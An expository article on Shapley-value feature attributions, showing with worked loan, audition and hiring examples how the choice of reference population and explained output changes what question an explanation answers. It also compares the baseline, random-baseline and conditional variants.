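# How the Reference Population Sets the Question a Shapley Explanation Answers

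## What a Shapley attribution measures

Shapley explanations are a family of methods that explain a single output of a machine-learning model by dividing the credit for it among the model's inputs. They are named after Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician who in 1953 published a rule for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Computer scientists later applied the rule to models, treating the inputs as participants. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) described this use of the rule as on its way to becoming the de facto approach, at a time when complex models were spreading into credit scoring, underwriting and medical diagnosis.

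Here, a model is a function f that takes a list of values, called features, that describe one case, and returns one number, called the prediction. For a loan applicant, the features might include income, existing debt and the number of recently opened accounts, and the prediction might be a credit score or an estimated probability of default. A feature attribution gives each feature a number for how much it moved the prediction away from a reference prediction.

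Measuring how far a prediction moved requires a starting point, and the model does not come with one. Whoever runs the explanation supplies it, either a single case or a group of cases (the reference population), often by leaving a software default unchanged.

### Sharing a payoff

Shapley's problem came from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of groups that act together. A set of n players jointly earns some payoff. Any smaller group S of those players, called a coalition, would have earned some other payoff, v(S). The problem is to determine how much of the total each player should get.

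Paying each player what he would earn alone usually fails to use up the total, since players help one another or duplicate one another's work. Shapley's solution is easiest to picture as people entering a room one at a time. Each person gets credit for the change in the payoff at the moment of entering. That credit depends on who was already in the room, so the calculation runs through every possible order of entry and averages the results. The average is the player's Shapley value. As a formula, the value of player i is

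φᵢ = Σ over S of ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where S runs over every coalition that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in it. The second bracket is the change that i makes on joining S. The first bracket is the share of all entry orders in which exactly the members of S come in before i: there are |S|! ways to arrange those who came earlier, (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those still to come, and n! orders altogether. With three players, a given player enters first in a third of the orders and last in another third, and in the remaining third enters second, behind one or the other of the two colleagues with equal frequency.

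Much of the rule's reputation comes from a uniqueness theorem. The rule is the only one under which a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, two players who always contribute equally get equal shares, the shares add up to the whole payoff, and each player's share in a sum of two games is the sum of that player's shares in the two games. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, note that game theorists have long valued the last condition more for its convenience than for its justification.

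A more basic difficulty with models is that Shapley's theorem assumes a known payoff for every coalition, while a model supplies one only for the full set of features. Researchers have to choose how to define the other payoffs. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) reviewed the methods researchers had used and found that they give very different attributions for the same prediction, even though Shapley's theorem justifies each equally well.

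### Filling in the missing features

In a Shapley explanation, the features are the players. The explained input, written x, is the case being explained, such as one loan applicant. A coalition is a set of features that keep the applicant's own values. The features outside the coalition also need values, because the model f requires a value for every feature. For example, a scoring formula that divides debt by income can't return a score when the debt is blank.

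One way to leave features out is to train a separate model on every subset of the features, and Sundararajan and Najmi cite early work that did so. With ten features, that means training about a thousand models. The attribution would also depend on all of those models, though only one of them scored the applicant.

The more common way keeps the one model and borrows the missing values from another case. That other case is the reference, or baseline, written r. A hybrid input takes some of its values from the explained input and the rest from the reference. Merrick and Taly write it z(x, r, S): the features in S have the values they have in x, and all other features have the values they have in r. When S is empty the hybrid is simply the reference, and when S contains every feature the hybrid is the applicant. The payoff of a coalition is then

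v(S) = f(z(x, r, S)) − f(r)

which is the distance the prediction has moved from the reference prediction once the features in S have taken the applicant's values. Using one reference in this way gives baseline Shapley; other versions average over a whole reference population (random-baseline Shapley) or over cases that share the known features' values (conditional Shapley).

Hybrids are artificial, and sometimes impossible. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three features, the third of which is always the product of the first two. A hybrid that takes its first two values from one case and its third from another breaks that relation, so the model must make a prediction for a kind of input that was never in its training data. The same problem arises with loan data if a lender's file has columns for income, debt and the ratio between them. Swapping one column at a time yields applicants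 whose ratio contradicts their income and debt, and the attribution includes the model's predictions for these impossible applicants in its average.

### One applicant against one reference

A small invented case shows the whole procedure. A lender scores applicants by subtracting their debt, as a percentage of annual income, from 100, and approves anyone who scores 70 or more. The applicant earns $40,000 and owes $20,000, so the score is 50 and the lender turns the application down. The reference is an approved applicant who earns $50,000 and owes $10,000, for a score of 80. Two features give four combinations:

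| Values taken from the applicant | Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the reference) | $50,000 | $10,000 | 80 |
| Income only | $40,000 | $10,000 | 75 |
| Debt only | $50,000 | $20,000 | 60 |
| Both (the applicant) | $40,000 | $20,000 | 50 |

The two middle rows are hybrids. Nobody with those figures applied for a loan.

We can move from the reference to the applicant in two orders. If income changes first, the score drops from 80 to 75, and then to 50 when debt changes, so income accounts for −5 and debt for −25. If debt changes first, the score drops from 80 to 60 and then to 50, so debt accounts for −20 and income for −10. The attributions differ because a lower income reduces the score more when debt is higher. Averaging over the two orders gives −7.5 for income and −22.5 for debt.

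These two numbers add up to −30, which is the applicant's 50 minus the reference applicant's 80. That always happens, and the reason is simple. Each order is a walk from f(r) to f(x), one feature at a time, so the steps along it must add up to the difference between the two ends. An average of walks with the same total has that total too. This is the sum rule (game theorists call it efficiency):

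φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(r)

For a given applicant, the reference prediction determines the total to be divided among the features. If the reference applicant had scored 55, there would have been only 5 points to divide, and the same rejected applicant would have received a different explanation. The individual shares can change by more than the total does, and a feature's share can even change sign.

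Under a single reference, a feature can get an attribution of zero because the model ignores it or because the two people have the same value for it. Suppose the reference applicant had earned $40,000, like the applicant, and owed $10,000. Swapping one income for the other would then change nothing in any order, so income would get exactly zero and debt would get the whole −25, even though the lender's formula divides by income.

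Kumar and colleagues warn against reading attributions as advice. In the example, an applicant who paid the debt down to $10,000 on the same income would gain 25 points, enough for approval at 75. The attribution for debt is −22.5, because it averages that gain with the 20-point change measured at somebody else's income. Kumar and colleagues give their own example, a model with one feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², in a population where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average prediction is 0. A person with x = 1 has a prediction of 2, the most the formula can give, so the feature gets an attribution of +2 against the average. A higher x would lower the prediction, though that person might well take the +2 to mean that it would help.

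### Facts and foils

An attribution measures the difference between two predictions, split up by feature. It suits questions of the form "why this prediction rather than the reference prediction?" Merrick and Taly read it that way, as do Kumar and colleagues. Such questions are called contrastive, and their answers are contrastive explanations. Philosophers and psychologists had worked on them long before anyone applied Shapley's rule to a model.

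Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question and held that the wording alone does not determine what is being asked. In his example, "Why is this conductor warped?", the context has to supply, among other things, a contrast class, meaning the set of alternatives against which the warping needs explaining. One engineer may be asking why this conductor warped when the others in the same rig stayed straight. Another may be asking why it warped rather than snapped.

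The terms fact and foil come from the philosopher Peter Lipton. The fact is what happened, and the foil is the alternative it is compared with. *Making a Difference* uses a famine in India as an example. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to stock food may explain why it struck India rather than other countries. Lipton holds that a good answer cites a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the foil's case, which is close to what the hybrid calculation does. If Smith and Jones both had syphilis, then syphilis cannot explain why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a late complication of the disease, even though it caused Smith's illness. Income likewise got a zero above because both applicants earned $40,000. The parallel is only partial, because Lipton is writing about causes in the world, while a Shapley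 attribution concerns what moves the output of a formula.

Lipton also answers the natural complaint that a rejected applicant wants to know about her own case, not about some other borrower. Smith's illness did not protect Jones, and one applicant's rejection does not cause another's approval. On Lipton's view, the second person is a stand-in, and asking about Jones is a manageable way of asking how things would have been for Smith without the illness.

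The philosopher Germund Hesslow proposed that causal explanation works by comparing the target case with a counterfactual contrast case. Hilton (1991) took up the proposal in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, a psychological account of how people explain things to each other.

The source of the foil is partly psychological. Kahneman and Miller (1986) argued in *Norm Theory* that people judge an event against alternatives that the event itself brings to mind, assembling them afterwards instead of consulting an existing expectation. In their example, Marty is known to be fond of his aunt and given to emotional displays, but he does not cry at her funeral. An observer may find this surprising even if Marty rarely cries and nobody else at the funeral cries. The surprise depends on an alternative the observer has constructed, which a tally of how often people cry at funerals would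 not have produced. A reference population, by contrast, is a table of past cases that somebody chose in advance, usually without knowing who would ask for an explanation or what would surprise them.

In explainable AI, the field concerned with making AI systems understandable to people, the standard source on this is Miller's (2017) review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. It covers more than 250 social science publications, and the first finding Miller lists is that people ask why one event happened instead of another, even when they mention only one. He also notes a dissenting view from the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that certain questions, typically those that arise from curiosity, ask only for the causal history of a fact and imply no alternative.

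Someone who accepts the contrastive view can still doubt that a Shapley attribution gives people the kind of answer they want. Kumar and colleagues argue that each step in each order is its own contrast between the score with a feature swapped and the score without the swap, given whatever else has already changed. People select among contrasts and care about one or two, but a Shapley value averages over all of them, and Kumar and colleagues doubt that the average is a sensible summary. In the loan example, the four contrasts are −5, −10, −20 and −25, and the applicant probably cares most about the last because it starts from her own income. The objection does not affect the sum rule, under which the attributions still add up to the difference between two predictions.

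Miller illustrates an unstated foil with the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the questioner expected her to leave it closed, but not if they wondered why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, since being hot is equally a reason to do that. A listener can usually tell from tone and circumstances which is meant, or ask. "Why did you turn me down?" is ambiguous in the same way. The applicant may be comparing the rejection with the approval they had hoped for, with a neighbour who got a loan last month, or with their own successful application two years ago. A Shapley calculation needs numbers for r, and choosing them settles the comparison, whether or not anyone has asked the applicant which one they meant.

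## Stating the comparison the question calls for

Merrick and Taly address this ambiguity by stating the comparison before calculating anything. Their first step, formulate, turns the request for an explanation into a contrastive question that names one or more relevant references. The second, approximate, samples those references and calculates attributions. The third, explain, summarises the attributions, using confidence intervals to show sampling error and clustering where a single average would mislead.

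Merrick and Taly use the example of a program that grades student work and gives one submission a B+. A student who asks why probably wants to know what kept it from an A−, the next grade up, so Merrick and Taly would draw the references from submissions that earned an A−. Drawing from the whole pool would include weaker submissions, and part of the answer would explain why this one did better than a C. They want the person receiving the explanation to choose the references deliberately, instead of leaving them as an implementation detail.

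In *Rational Shapley Values*, Watson (2021) lets the person asking for an explanation narrow the reference cases. The question "why did the model predict this for me?" doesn't restrict them, but she can add the alternative outcome she has in mind, which of her features to hold fixed, such as her age, and which combinations of the remaining features are realistic. Each addition shrinks the set of possible reference cases, and Watson computes Shapley values only from those that remain. In one of his examples, a person with an average credit score wants to know why it isn't better than average. SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley explanations, normally compares a prediction with the average over a dataset. By the sum rule, this person's attributions would then add up to roughly zero, and they would not explain what separates her from better scorers.

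### Who is asking

Watson gives four reasons for explaining a model: to audit it for bias, to check that it performs properly, to learn about the process behind the data, and to tell people how to get a different outcome. Most of these reasons arise among the people a lender deals with, and their questions call for different reference populations.

| Who asks | Question | References it implies |
|---|---|---|
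| Rejected applicant | Why did you reject me rather than approve me? | Approved applicants |
| Loan officer, after a customer the model rated as ordinary has defaulted | Why didn't the model rate this customer as riskier? | Past customers who defaulted |
| Model developer | Why does the model get this case wrong? | Similar cases that it gets right |
| Fairness auditor | Does the model mark people down for their gender or age? | All applicants, at least to begin with |

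Merrick and Taly ask the applicant's question about a model of default risk built from the records of Lending Club, an online lender. They take a high-income borrower with a score of 0.28 and set a cutoff that accepts 15% of applications, so this borrower is rejected. They then ask why the borrower scored 0.28 compared with the accepted applications. With that cutoff, 85% of an unfiltered comparison group would also have been rejected, and a rejected applicant is unlikely to have that group in mind. An applicant who mainly wants to know what to change may need a narrower group. Pliatsika, in *We need to explain our explanations*, suggests similar people, whose circumstances the applicant could realistically reach.

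The loan officer's question comes from Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021), in *Do not explain without context*. They trained a model on ten variables from a public credit dataset and picked a customer who had defaulted even though the predicted risk was close to the median. They explained the prediction against all customers, against those who repaid, and against those who defaulted. Monthly income was the most important feature against all customers and against those who repaid. Against defaulters, the number of payments the customer had made 90 days late and the use of revolving credit mattered more than income, and the attribution for revolving credit changed sign. Woźnica and colleagues recommend that the bank use defaulters as the reference, since it wants to know why the model underestimated this customer's risk. They also found that the explanation against all customers resembled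 the one against those who repaid, because most customers had repaid, so a bank that used all customers as the reference would mostly be comparing its defaulter with good customers.

The same person can need more than one reference. Woźnica and colleagues modelled the market value of footballers and explained the valuation of Yuriy Lodygin, a goalkeeper with a goalkeeping reflexes score of 82. Reflexes made the largest contribution to his value relative to all players, but his agent learns little from this beyond the fact that he is a goalkeeper. The contribution was smaller but still positive relative to all goalkeepers, and negative relative to the most highly valued goalkeepers. Only the comparison with the top goalkeepers is much use to an agent who wants to know where Lodygin should improve.

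There is no agreed method yet for choosing a reference to suit a question. Pliatsika calls for a taxonomy matching stakeholders' goals to standard settings, and proposes the whole population as a possible reference for audits of systemic bias. Pliatsika's case study, described below, gives some reason to doubt that an auditor should use only that reference.

### The reference and the output

A foil can enter the calculation through the reference population or through the output being explained. The reference population supplies the missing feature values in each hybrid input. The output is the quantity the calculation tracks as the features change. An analyst can explain the model's raw score or first convert it into something else, such as a yes or no. Pliatsika calls this conversion a profit function, after the payoffs in game theory.

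The two are easy to confuse because the same words describe both. In the grading example, "why not an A−?" might mean taking A− submissions as references. It might also mean explaining the output "is the grade an A−?", which is 1 for an A− and 0 for any other grade. The hybrids could then come from any pool of submissions, and only those graded A− would count. A hybrid that earned an A would have an output of 0, just like the B+. A student who would be happy with an A should ask for the output "A− or better".

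In the invented lender example from the previous section, changing the output changes the explanation even though the reference stays the same. With the score as the output, income got −7.5 and debt −22.5. If the output is instead "approved?", with the cutoff at 70, the reference applicant (80) and the hybrid with the rejected applicant's income (75) become 1, while the hybrid with his debt (60) and the rejected applicant himself (50) become 0. Swapping in his debt turns a 1 into a 0 in either order, and swapping in his income never changes anything, so debt gets −1 and income gets 0. His lower income did lower his score, but with this reference it had no part in the change from approval to rejection.

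### A rejected contestant

Pliatsika's audition case study changes both the reference and the output. It uses an artificial dataset of 28,000 people who want an audition for a survival show. Each has three features, which stand for muscle mass, height and gender (the first two on arbitrary scales), and the outcome is "no", "maybe" or "yes". Pliatsika wrote the rules, so there is no doubt about the right answer:

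- muscle mass of 50 or less gets a "no", and above 100 gets a "yes";
- between those limits, a man gets a "maybe" whatever his height;
- between those limits, a woman gets a "maybe" if her height is above 50, and otherwise a "no".

A neural network trained on 70% of this data reached an accuracy of 99.3%. The contestant is a woman with a muscle mass of 91 and a height of 47, and she got a "no". Her agent wants to know why she didn't at least get a "maybe".

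Pliatsika first explains the model's output against the whole training set, as SHAP does by default. Muscle mass is the most important feature, and gender also ranks high. Pliatsika then uses only the people who got a "maybe" as references, and changes the output being explained to whether the outcome is "maybe". Muscle mass now contributes nothing, and gender is the main reason for the outcome.

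The rules support the targeted explanation. A contestant can get a "maybe" in two ways, and both require a muscle mass between 50 and 100, which she has. She would also have to be a man or be taller, so only gender and height can separate her from the people who got a "maybe". An agent who read the standard explanation might have advised her to build muscle.

Since Pliatsika changed the reference and the output together, the case study doesn't show which change caused the difference. The rules are simple enough to check this by hand. The table below treats the rules as the model and uses whole people as references, in the same proportions as in Pliatsika's dataset. Where the output is a score, "no" counts as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2.

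| Reference population | Output explained | Muscle mass | Height | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Score of 0, 1 or 2 | −0.36 | −0.21 | −0.28 |
| Everyone | Is it "maybe"? | +0.22 | −0.21 | −0.28 |
| People who got "maybe" | Score of 0, 1 or 2 | 0 | −0.43 | −0.57 |
| People who got "maybe" | Is it "maybe"? | 0 | −0.43 | −0.57 |

The top row has the same order of importance that Pliatsika reports for the standard explanation. The bottom two rows are identical, so in this case the change in the explanation comes from the reference. The contestant and everyone who got a "maybe" have muscle mass in the middle band, so no hybrid of them can get a "yes", and the two outputs always agree. Changing only the output makes muscle mass count in her favour, because muscle mass in the middle band is a qualification for a "maybe" and 58% of people don't have it.

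The figures in the bottom rows come from three kinds of reference. About 38% of the people who got a "maybe" are men with a height of 50 or less. Giving such a man her gender turns his "maybe" into a "no" whether or not he also gets her height, so gender gets the whole −1. Another 38% are men above 50. They get a "no" only when given both her gender and her height, so each feature gets −0.5. The remaining 24% are women, all above 50. They already share her gender, so height gets the whole −1. The average over all these references is −0.57 for gender and −0.43 for height.

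Gender accounts for about a third of the gap when the reference is everyone, and more than half when it is the people who got a "maybe". Pliatsika notes that such a difference could decide whether the outcome counts as discriminatory, depending on the definition of discrimination. The whole population dilutes the effect because the gender rule applies only in the middle band, and most people fall outside it. A reference can also hide the rule completely. If the reference were only the women who got a "maybe", gender would get exactly zero and height the full −1, even though a man with her muscle mass and height would have got a "maybe". The population may be a sensible place to start an audit, but an auditor who suspects a particular rule needs references that differ from the person on the protected feature and come from the region where the rule applies.

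Pliatsika also uses the audition data for a developer's question. The network gives a few people a "no" when the rules give them a "maybe". For these people, Pliatsika found the most similar contestants whom the network had classified correctly, some with a "no" and some with a "maybe", and computed attributions for all of them with "is it maybe?" as the output. The misclassified people had almost the same attributions as the people who rightly got a "no". Those who rightly got a "maybe" differed mainly in the contribution of height. This suggested that the network was underrating height for the misclassified people. Varying height alone supported this, as the network's answer flipped at about 50.3 instead of 50. Pliatsika explained the similar contestants separately and compared the explanations, rather than using those contestants as references in the hybrids. This is another way to use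 a developer's foil.

### When the foil is nobody's expectation

Kumar and colleagues object to using the mean prediction as the default comparison. If people ask for explanations when an outcome surprises them, the foil should be an outcome they expected. But there may be no possible case whose prediction equals the mean, so the statistical "expected value" may not be what anyone familiar with the situation expects. In the audition data, the mean score over everyone is 0.86, which no contestant can get. Comparing with the mean explains to the agent why his client got a "no" rather than a score slightly below a "maybe".

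The reply, which Kumar and colleagues take from Merrick and Taly, is that the references can be chosen. The question becomes "why this prediction rather than that of r?", with r drawn from a chosen group. Kumar and colleagues accept this as a slightly different contrastive explanation, but add that somebody has to specify the group and that the hybrids still fall outside the model's training data.

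The reply answers the narrow complaint about the mean fairly well. Every reference is now a case with its own prediction, and the mean score among the people who got a "maybe" is exactly 1, an outcome that contestants do receive. But a group such as "accepted applications" can contain a wide range of scores, and its mean may again match nobody in it. Using a narrower group or looking at the individual comparisons behind the average would help.

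The reply is less useful to someone who wants to act on the explanation. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading attributions as advice, and their warning holds even when the reference has a desirable outcome. From the contestant's attributions of −0.57 and −0.43, a reader might expect that changing either feature would move her about halfway from "no" to "maybe". Under the rules, being taller would be enough on its own to move her all the way, and so would being a man.

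Merrick and Taly let the person receiving the explanation choose the comparison, but that person may never get the chance, and *Explainable AI* (2017) points out that eliciting a contrast case from someone may not be easy. Miller thinks some applications could simply ask for one. Others would have to infer it, for example from whatever is abnormal about the case being explained, or even from eye gaze and gestures. A lender that rejects an applicant by letter can't observe the applicant's gaze or gestures. In practice the lender will often choose the comparison, and it has its own interest in how the rejection looks.

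Some researchers prefer one standard reference for everybody. Pliatsika gives the case for this, that a standard spares people confusing options and makes explanations easier to compare across models, but replies that a fixed reference also fixes the question, possibly to one that nobody asked. That reply seems right for the contestant and her agent, but less so for an auditor comparing the attributions of a thousand applicants, since two people's numbers are hard to compare if each set measures the distance from a different group. A lender could reasonably use a fixed reference for its audits and a chosen one for its letters.

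### Which foils help people

All of this assumes that a well-chosen foil helps people. There is some evidence that it does, though the most relevant experiment did not involve Shapley values. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, recruited 800 US adults online and kept 628 after excluding those who had rushed, stalled or answered almost at random. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters such as Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. Everyone did five tasks alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. The score on the last five tasks, adjusted for the score on the first five, measured learning.

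One group had no AI. Another got the AI's suggestion with all the reasons in its favour, which Buçinca and colleagues call a unilateral explanation. The remaining three groups got contrastive explanations, which covered only the points on which the AI's choice differed from an alternative. For the first of these, the alternative was the wrong answer that a separate model, trained on other people's unaided choices, predicted most people would give. In Natalie's case, participants in this group read that many people would choose resistance training, and why pilates would do more for her flexibility. For the second, the alternative was chosen at random. The third group answered first and then saw the AI's choice contrasted with their own.

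| Help received | Correct afterwards, working alone |
|---|---|
| Contrast with a predicted human answer | 47% |
| Contrast with the participant's own answer | 43% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% |
| Unilateral explanation | 39% |
| No AI | 32% |

The predicted foil beat the unilateral explanation by 0.35 standard deviations, a modest effect that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It beat the random foil by only 0.26 standard deviations, a marginally significant difference (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues think one reason is that a random exercise from the list still suited the character in some respect. So the experiment supports contrastive explanations more firmly than any particular way of choosing the foil. Even the participant's own answer did no better as a foil than the predicted one, and people in that group felt less competent and less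 free in their choices.

People who saw the predicted foil also felt freer in their choices than people who saw a unilateral explanation, but their choices were no more accurate. With the AI's help, the groups shown a predicted foil, their own answer as the foil, or a unilateral explanation all chose correctly between 56% and 58% of the time. The AI was a simulation designed to give wrong advice in about 29% of tasks. People who saw contrastive explanations followed the wrong advice about as often as those who saw unilateral ones. The predicted foil helped people with a more open-minded thinking style more than it helped others. The study used one task with online workers, and Buçinca and colleagues did not test whether the gains lasted.

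It is uncertain how far this carries over to Shapley explanations. Buçinca and colleagues class SHAP with the unilateral methods, although SHAP values do compare a prediction with the average prediction, a contrast users may never notice. The unilateral explanations in the experiment were short texts written by a language model, without attributions. The foil was also an alternative output, a different exercise for the same person, Natalie, so the experiment did not test whether comparing her with one group of people helps more than comparing her with another.

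Studies of SHAP itself have tested something different. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Weerts and others that found no evidence that SHAP explanations helped people judge whether predictions were correct. Buçinca and colleagues expect their approach to be most useful when there are many possible outcomes, because with only two the foil is obvious. A loan decision usually has only two, so the foil for a rejected applicant is approval. Someone must still choose which approved people to use as references, and their experiment did not cover that choice.

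## One reference, many references or a conditional average

A lender that chooses approved applicants as references must still decide how to use them. It could compare a rejected applicant with one approved borrower, with each approved borrower in turn, or with a composite who has the group's average income and debt. It could also narrow the group in steps, first to borrowers who share the applicant's income, then to those who also share her debt. Each procedure produces Shapley values, but the values generally differ.

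The three main versions differ only in the rule that gives each coalition S its payoff. With z(x, r, S) for the hybrid input, as before, and D for the reference population, Sundararajan and Najmi define them in this way:

- Baseline Shapley (BShap): v(S) = f(z(x, r, S)), for one reference r.
- Random-baseline Shapley (RBShap): v(S) = the average of f(z(x, r, S)) over all references r in D.
- Conditional Shapley (CES): v(S) = the average of f over the cases in D that have the applicant's values for every feature in S.

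Subtracting a constant such as f(r) from every payoff would change nothing, because the Shapley formula uses only differences between payoffs.

BShap explains why one applicant's score differs from another's. RBShap makes this comparison with each member of a group and averages the results. Suppose someone knows only the model and the population, then learns the applicant's values one at a time. CES measures how much each value changes the score this person expects.

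### An average of comparisons

RBShap is exactly the average of the BShap attributions over the reference population. To see why, write w(S) for the weight |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! in the Shapley formula, and E for the average over references. The RBShap attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over S of w(S) × ( E[f(z(x, r, S ∪ {i}))] − E[f(z(x, r, S))] )

Both averages run over the same references, so their difference is the average of the differences. The weights depend only on the sizes of the coalitions, so they are the same for every reference, and the average can move outside the sum:

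φᵢ = E[ Σ over S of w(S) × ( f(z(x, r, S ∪ {i})) − f(z(x, r, S)) ) ]

The expression inside the outer brackets is the BShap attribution of feature i against the single reference r. Merrick and Taly prove this and use it to treat several older methods as different weightings of the same one-to-one comparisons.

An explanation against 10,000 approved applicants is therefore the mean of 10,000 explanations, one against each applicant. The −0.57 for gender in the audition case was such a mean, taken over comparisons that gave −1, −0.5 and 0. Comparisons with opposite signs can cancel, and the mean alone won't show that they did.

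The proof does not work for CES because the matching cases change from one coalition to the next, so there is no fixed set of references to average over.

### The average applicant and applicants on average

One shortcut is to average each column of the data and use the resulting row as a single reference. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, list this mean vector and a sample from the training data as separate choices of reference. They are right to separate the two choices, which can give different answers.

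The model f = x₁ × x₂ has two inputs, where x₁ is 1 for people with a steady job and x₂ is 1 for people who own a home. It returns 1 only for people with both. The explained input is (1, 1). Half the population has neither, (0, 0), and half has both, (1, 1), so the mean vector is (0.5, 0.5), which matches no one in the population.

| Reference | Neither value from the applicant | x₁ only | x₂ only | Both | Attribution of each feature |
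|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean vector (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 |
| A person with neither (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A person with both (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average over the population | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

Using the mean vector as the reference gives each feature 0.375, while RBShap gives each 0.25. The totals differ because the prediction for the mean vector is 0.25, but the mean of the predictions is 0.5. The attributions therefore have to add up to 0.75 with the mean vector and 0.5 with the population. If the applicant is told that the mean-vector calculation compared her with "the average applicant", that applicant is not a real person.

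For a linear model, using the mean vector as the single reference gives the same attributions as averaging over many references. If f is a sum of terms βᵢxᵢ plus a constant, BShap gives feature i exactly βᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ) against any reference r, so both methods give βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the feature's mean. Logistic regression, a standard model for credit decisions, is linear in the log odds of default but not in the probability of default. The mean vector is therefore a safe substitute when the lender explains the log odds, but it can mislead when the lender explains the probability.

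### Artificial populations

Some methods construct the reference population instead of taking it from the data. One builds each reference by drawing every feature separately from its own column, so a reference may have one person's income and another's debt. Statisticians call the resulting distribution the product of the marginals. Datta, Sen and Zick used it in their 2016 method, quantitative input influence (QII).

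In the job-and-home example, this population contains all four combinations in equal numbers, including people with a job and no home, who were absent from the original data. The average prediction falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and each feature gets 0.375. Using the mean vector as the reference gives the same attributions because this model is linear in each feature. Sundararajan and Najmi use the same example to show that mixing the columns before averaging can give materially different attributions from RBShap on the real data.

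A more drastic option is to sample every possible value of a feature with equal probability, however rare it is. Merrick and Taly (2019) tried this uniform population on a model that predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. They explained a low prediction for a person who, like over 90% of people in the data, had no capital gains. Uniform sampling gave almost every reference a capital gain, which raised the average reference prediction from 0.24 to 0.82. As a result, capital gains received an attribution of −0.79, compared with −0.03 when the references came from the actual data. The −0.79 reflects a real property of the model, that large capital gains lead to very high predictions, but that property has little bearing on this person.

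### The conditional average, row by row

Sundararajan and Najmi describe CES as a procedure on a table of past cases. It averages the model's predictions over the whole table, then takes the features in some order. At each feature, it deletes every row whose value for that feature differs from the explained person's and averages the predictions over the remaining rows. The change in the average is that feature's credit for that order. A feature's CES attribution is its average credit over all orders. The comparison group shrinks as more features become known, until only rows identical to the explained person are left.

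Merrick and Taly's mover-hiring example is small enough to work through by hand. A moving company uses a model to recommend applicants. Of every 100 applicants, 10 are women who are not good lifters, 40 are men who are not good lifters, and 50 are men who are good lifters. One model recommends every man, regardless of lifting ability, and another recommends only men who are good lifters. The explained applicant is a man who is a good lifter, and both models give him a score of 1.

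The model that recommends every man has an average score of 0.9 over the 100 applicants. If lifting comes first, the procedure deletes the 50 poor lifters, who include all the women. The remaining 50 are men, so the average rises to 1 and lifting gets 0.1. Gender then adds nothing. If gender comes first, it gets the 0.1 and lifting adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives each feature 0.05, even though the model does not use lifting.

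RBShap avoids this by swapping feature values while keeping everyone in the reference population. Gender accounts for the whole difference of 1 from each of the 10 women, and there is no difference from the 90 men. Averaged over all 100 people, gender gets 0.10 and lifting gets 0.

| Reference population | Model that recommends every man: gender | Lifting | Model that recommends men who lift well: gender | Lifting |
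|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching applicants only (CES) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| All applicants (RBShap) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| Product of the marginals | 0.10 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

CES credits lifting because lifting carries information about gender in this population. More generally, as Merrick and Taly point out, CES credits any feature correlated with the model's predictions, whether or not the model uses it. They also note that this matters for fairness, since the first model discriminates on gender alone but its CES explanation gives gender and lifting equal weight.

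Row deletion also breaks down when values are rarely repeated. Suppose nobody else in the table has the applicant's exact income, debt or age. Conditioning on any one of these features then deletes every row but hers, so whichever comes first is credited with the whole difference. Each feature comes first equally often, so all get the same attribution, whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi report that a tiny amount of noise would have this effect on a diabetes dataset of 442 patients. Counting close rows as matches avoids the problem, but the attributions then depend on how close a row must be, and the two found no clear way to choose that threshold. Their linear model of the diabetes data ignored seven of the ten features, but CES gave all seven some credit.

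### The dispute over conditioning

CES can also reverse the apparent direction of an effect. Sundararajan and Najmi give a model f = 100x + y and three equally common cases, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y always raises the prediction, but the CES attribution of y is +16.1 for (1, 0) and −7.9 for (1, 1), so a reader would conclude that the model penalises a high y. This happens because the only case with y = 0 also has x = 1, so learning that y is 0 raises the expected prediction.

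In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) trace such results to a confusion between observing and intervening. A model is a program whose inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. Asking what one input contributes means asking what would happen if somebody typed in a different value and left the other fields alone. Typing a new income into a lender's form doesn't change the debt field, so the remaining inputs should keep their usual distribution, which is the RBShap rule. This argument holds whether or not income affects debt in real life, because the number in the form is distinct from the person's actual income.

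The size of the problem depends on how correlated the features are. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, simulated two features, only one of which the model used. With no correlation, CES and RBShap should agree. As the correlation grew, the CES values of the unused feature spread further from zero, but its RBShap values were unaffected.

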